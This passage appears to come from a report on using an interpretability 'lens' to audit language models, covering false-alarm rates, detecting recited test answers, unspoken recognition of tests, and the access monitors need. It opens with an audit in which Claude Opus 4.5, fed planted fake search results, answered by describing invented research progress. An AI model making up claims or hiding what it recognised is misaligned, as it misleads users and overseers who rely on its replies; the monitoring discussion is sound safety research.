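The J-lens can provide a more specific reading. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results. In its reply, the model ignored the results and described invented research progress. An evaluator couldn't have told from the reply alone whether the model had overlooked the results or rejected them.

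### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a model recited 5% of its answers on a test. A detector flags 90% of the recited answers and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. For 1,000 answers, the result would be:

| | Recited | Worked out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
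| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, about a third, are right. An evaluator who removed all the flagged questions would discard more than twice as many good answers as recited ones.

It is easier to estimate how many answers the model recited than to say which ones. An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can subtract the expected false alarms from the 14% of answers it flagged:

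(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

This recovers the true share of 5%, but the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator believed that rate was 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to 2.6%. To measure the rate, researchers need answers they know the model worked out, and those are hard to find outside specially trained models and newly written questions.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every case. If a detector caught 60% of recited answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 76% of the answers it flagged would be recited. The layer-19 probe for Qwen has roughly these rates, if its labels are correct. Adding a second test also helps. If a second detector is as accurate as the one in the table and makes unrelated mistakes, 81% of the answers that both flag would be recited. Two lenses that share the model's unembedding would probably share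 some mistakes, so changing a number in the question would make a better second test.

Unspoken recognition of a test may be much rarer than 5%. If the autoencoder's 198 flags among 94,000 positions were all correct and it missed no cases, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would find 178 of those cases and raise about 9,380 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of the detector's flags would be correct.

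Long reasoning creates more chances for false alarms. When a 60-layer model writes a 5,000-token solution, a lens has 300,000 vectors to decode, one for each layer at each token. If one reading in a thousand showed a suspicious word by chance, that solution would produce 300 false alarms. Evaluators can reduce the number by choosing in advance which words and positions to check, such as the point where the model commits to an action.

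### Access to a model's internals

A lens requires access to a model's internal vectors. An evaluator who can only send prompts can still change numbers, paraphrase questions or ask a model to complete them, but can't decode a layer or swap a concept.

The usefulness of internal access for detecting recitation depends on what evaluators are allowed to do. To repeat the J-lens experiments, they would need to change a model's vectors while it runs, not just read transcripts. For detecting contamination, permission to search the training data might be more useful than any lens, because a search could show directly whether the data included a test question.

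Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the J-lens to flag transcripts for review at scale, since a reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. But a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly. Although they could read and change Claude's internal vectors, they do not claim that monitoring a model with the lens would be sufficient, and they regard it as an addition to other auditing tools.
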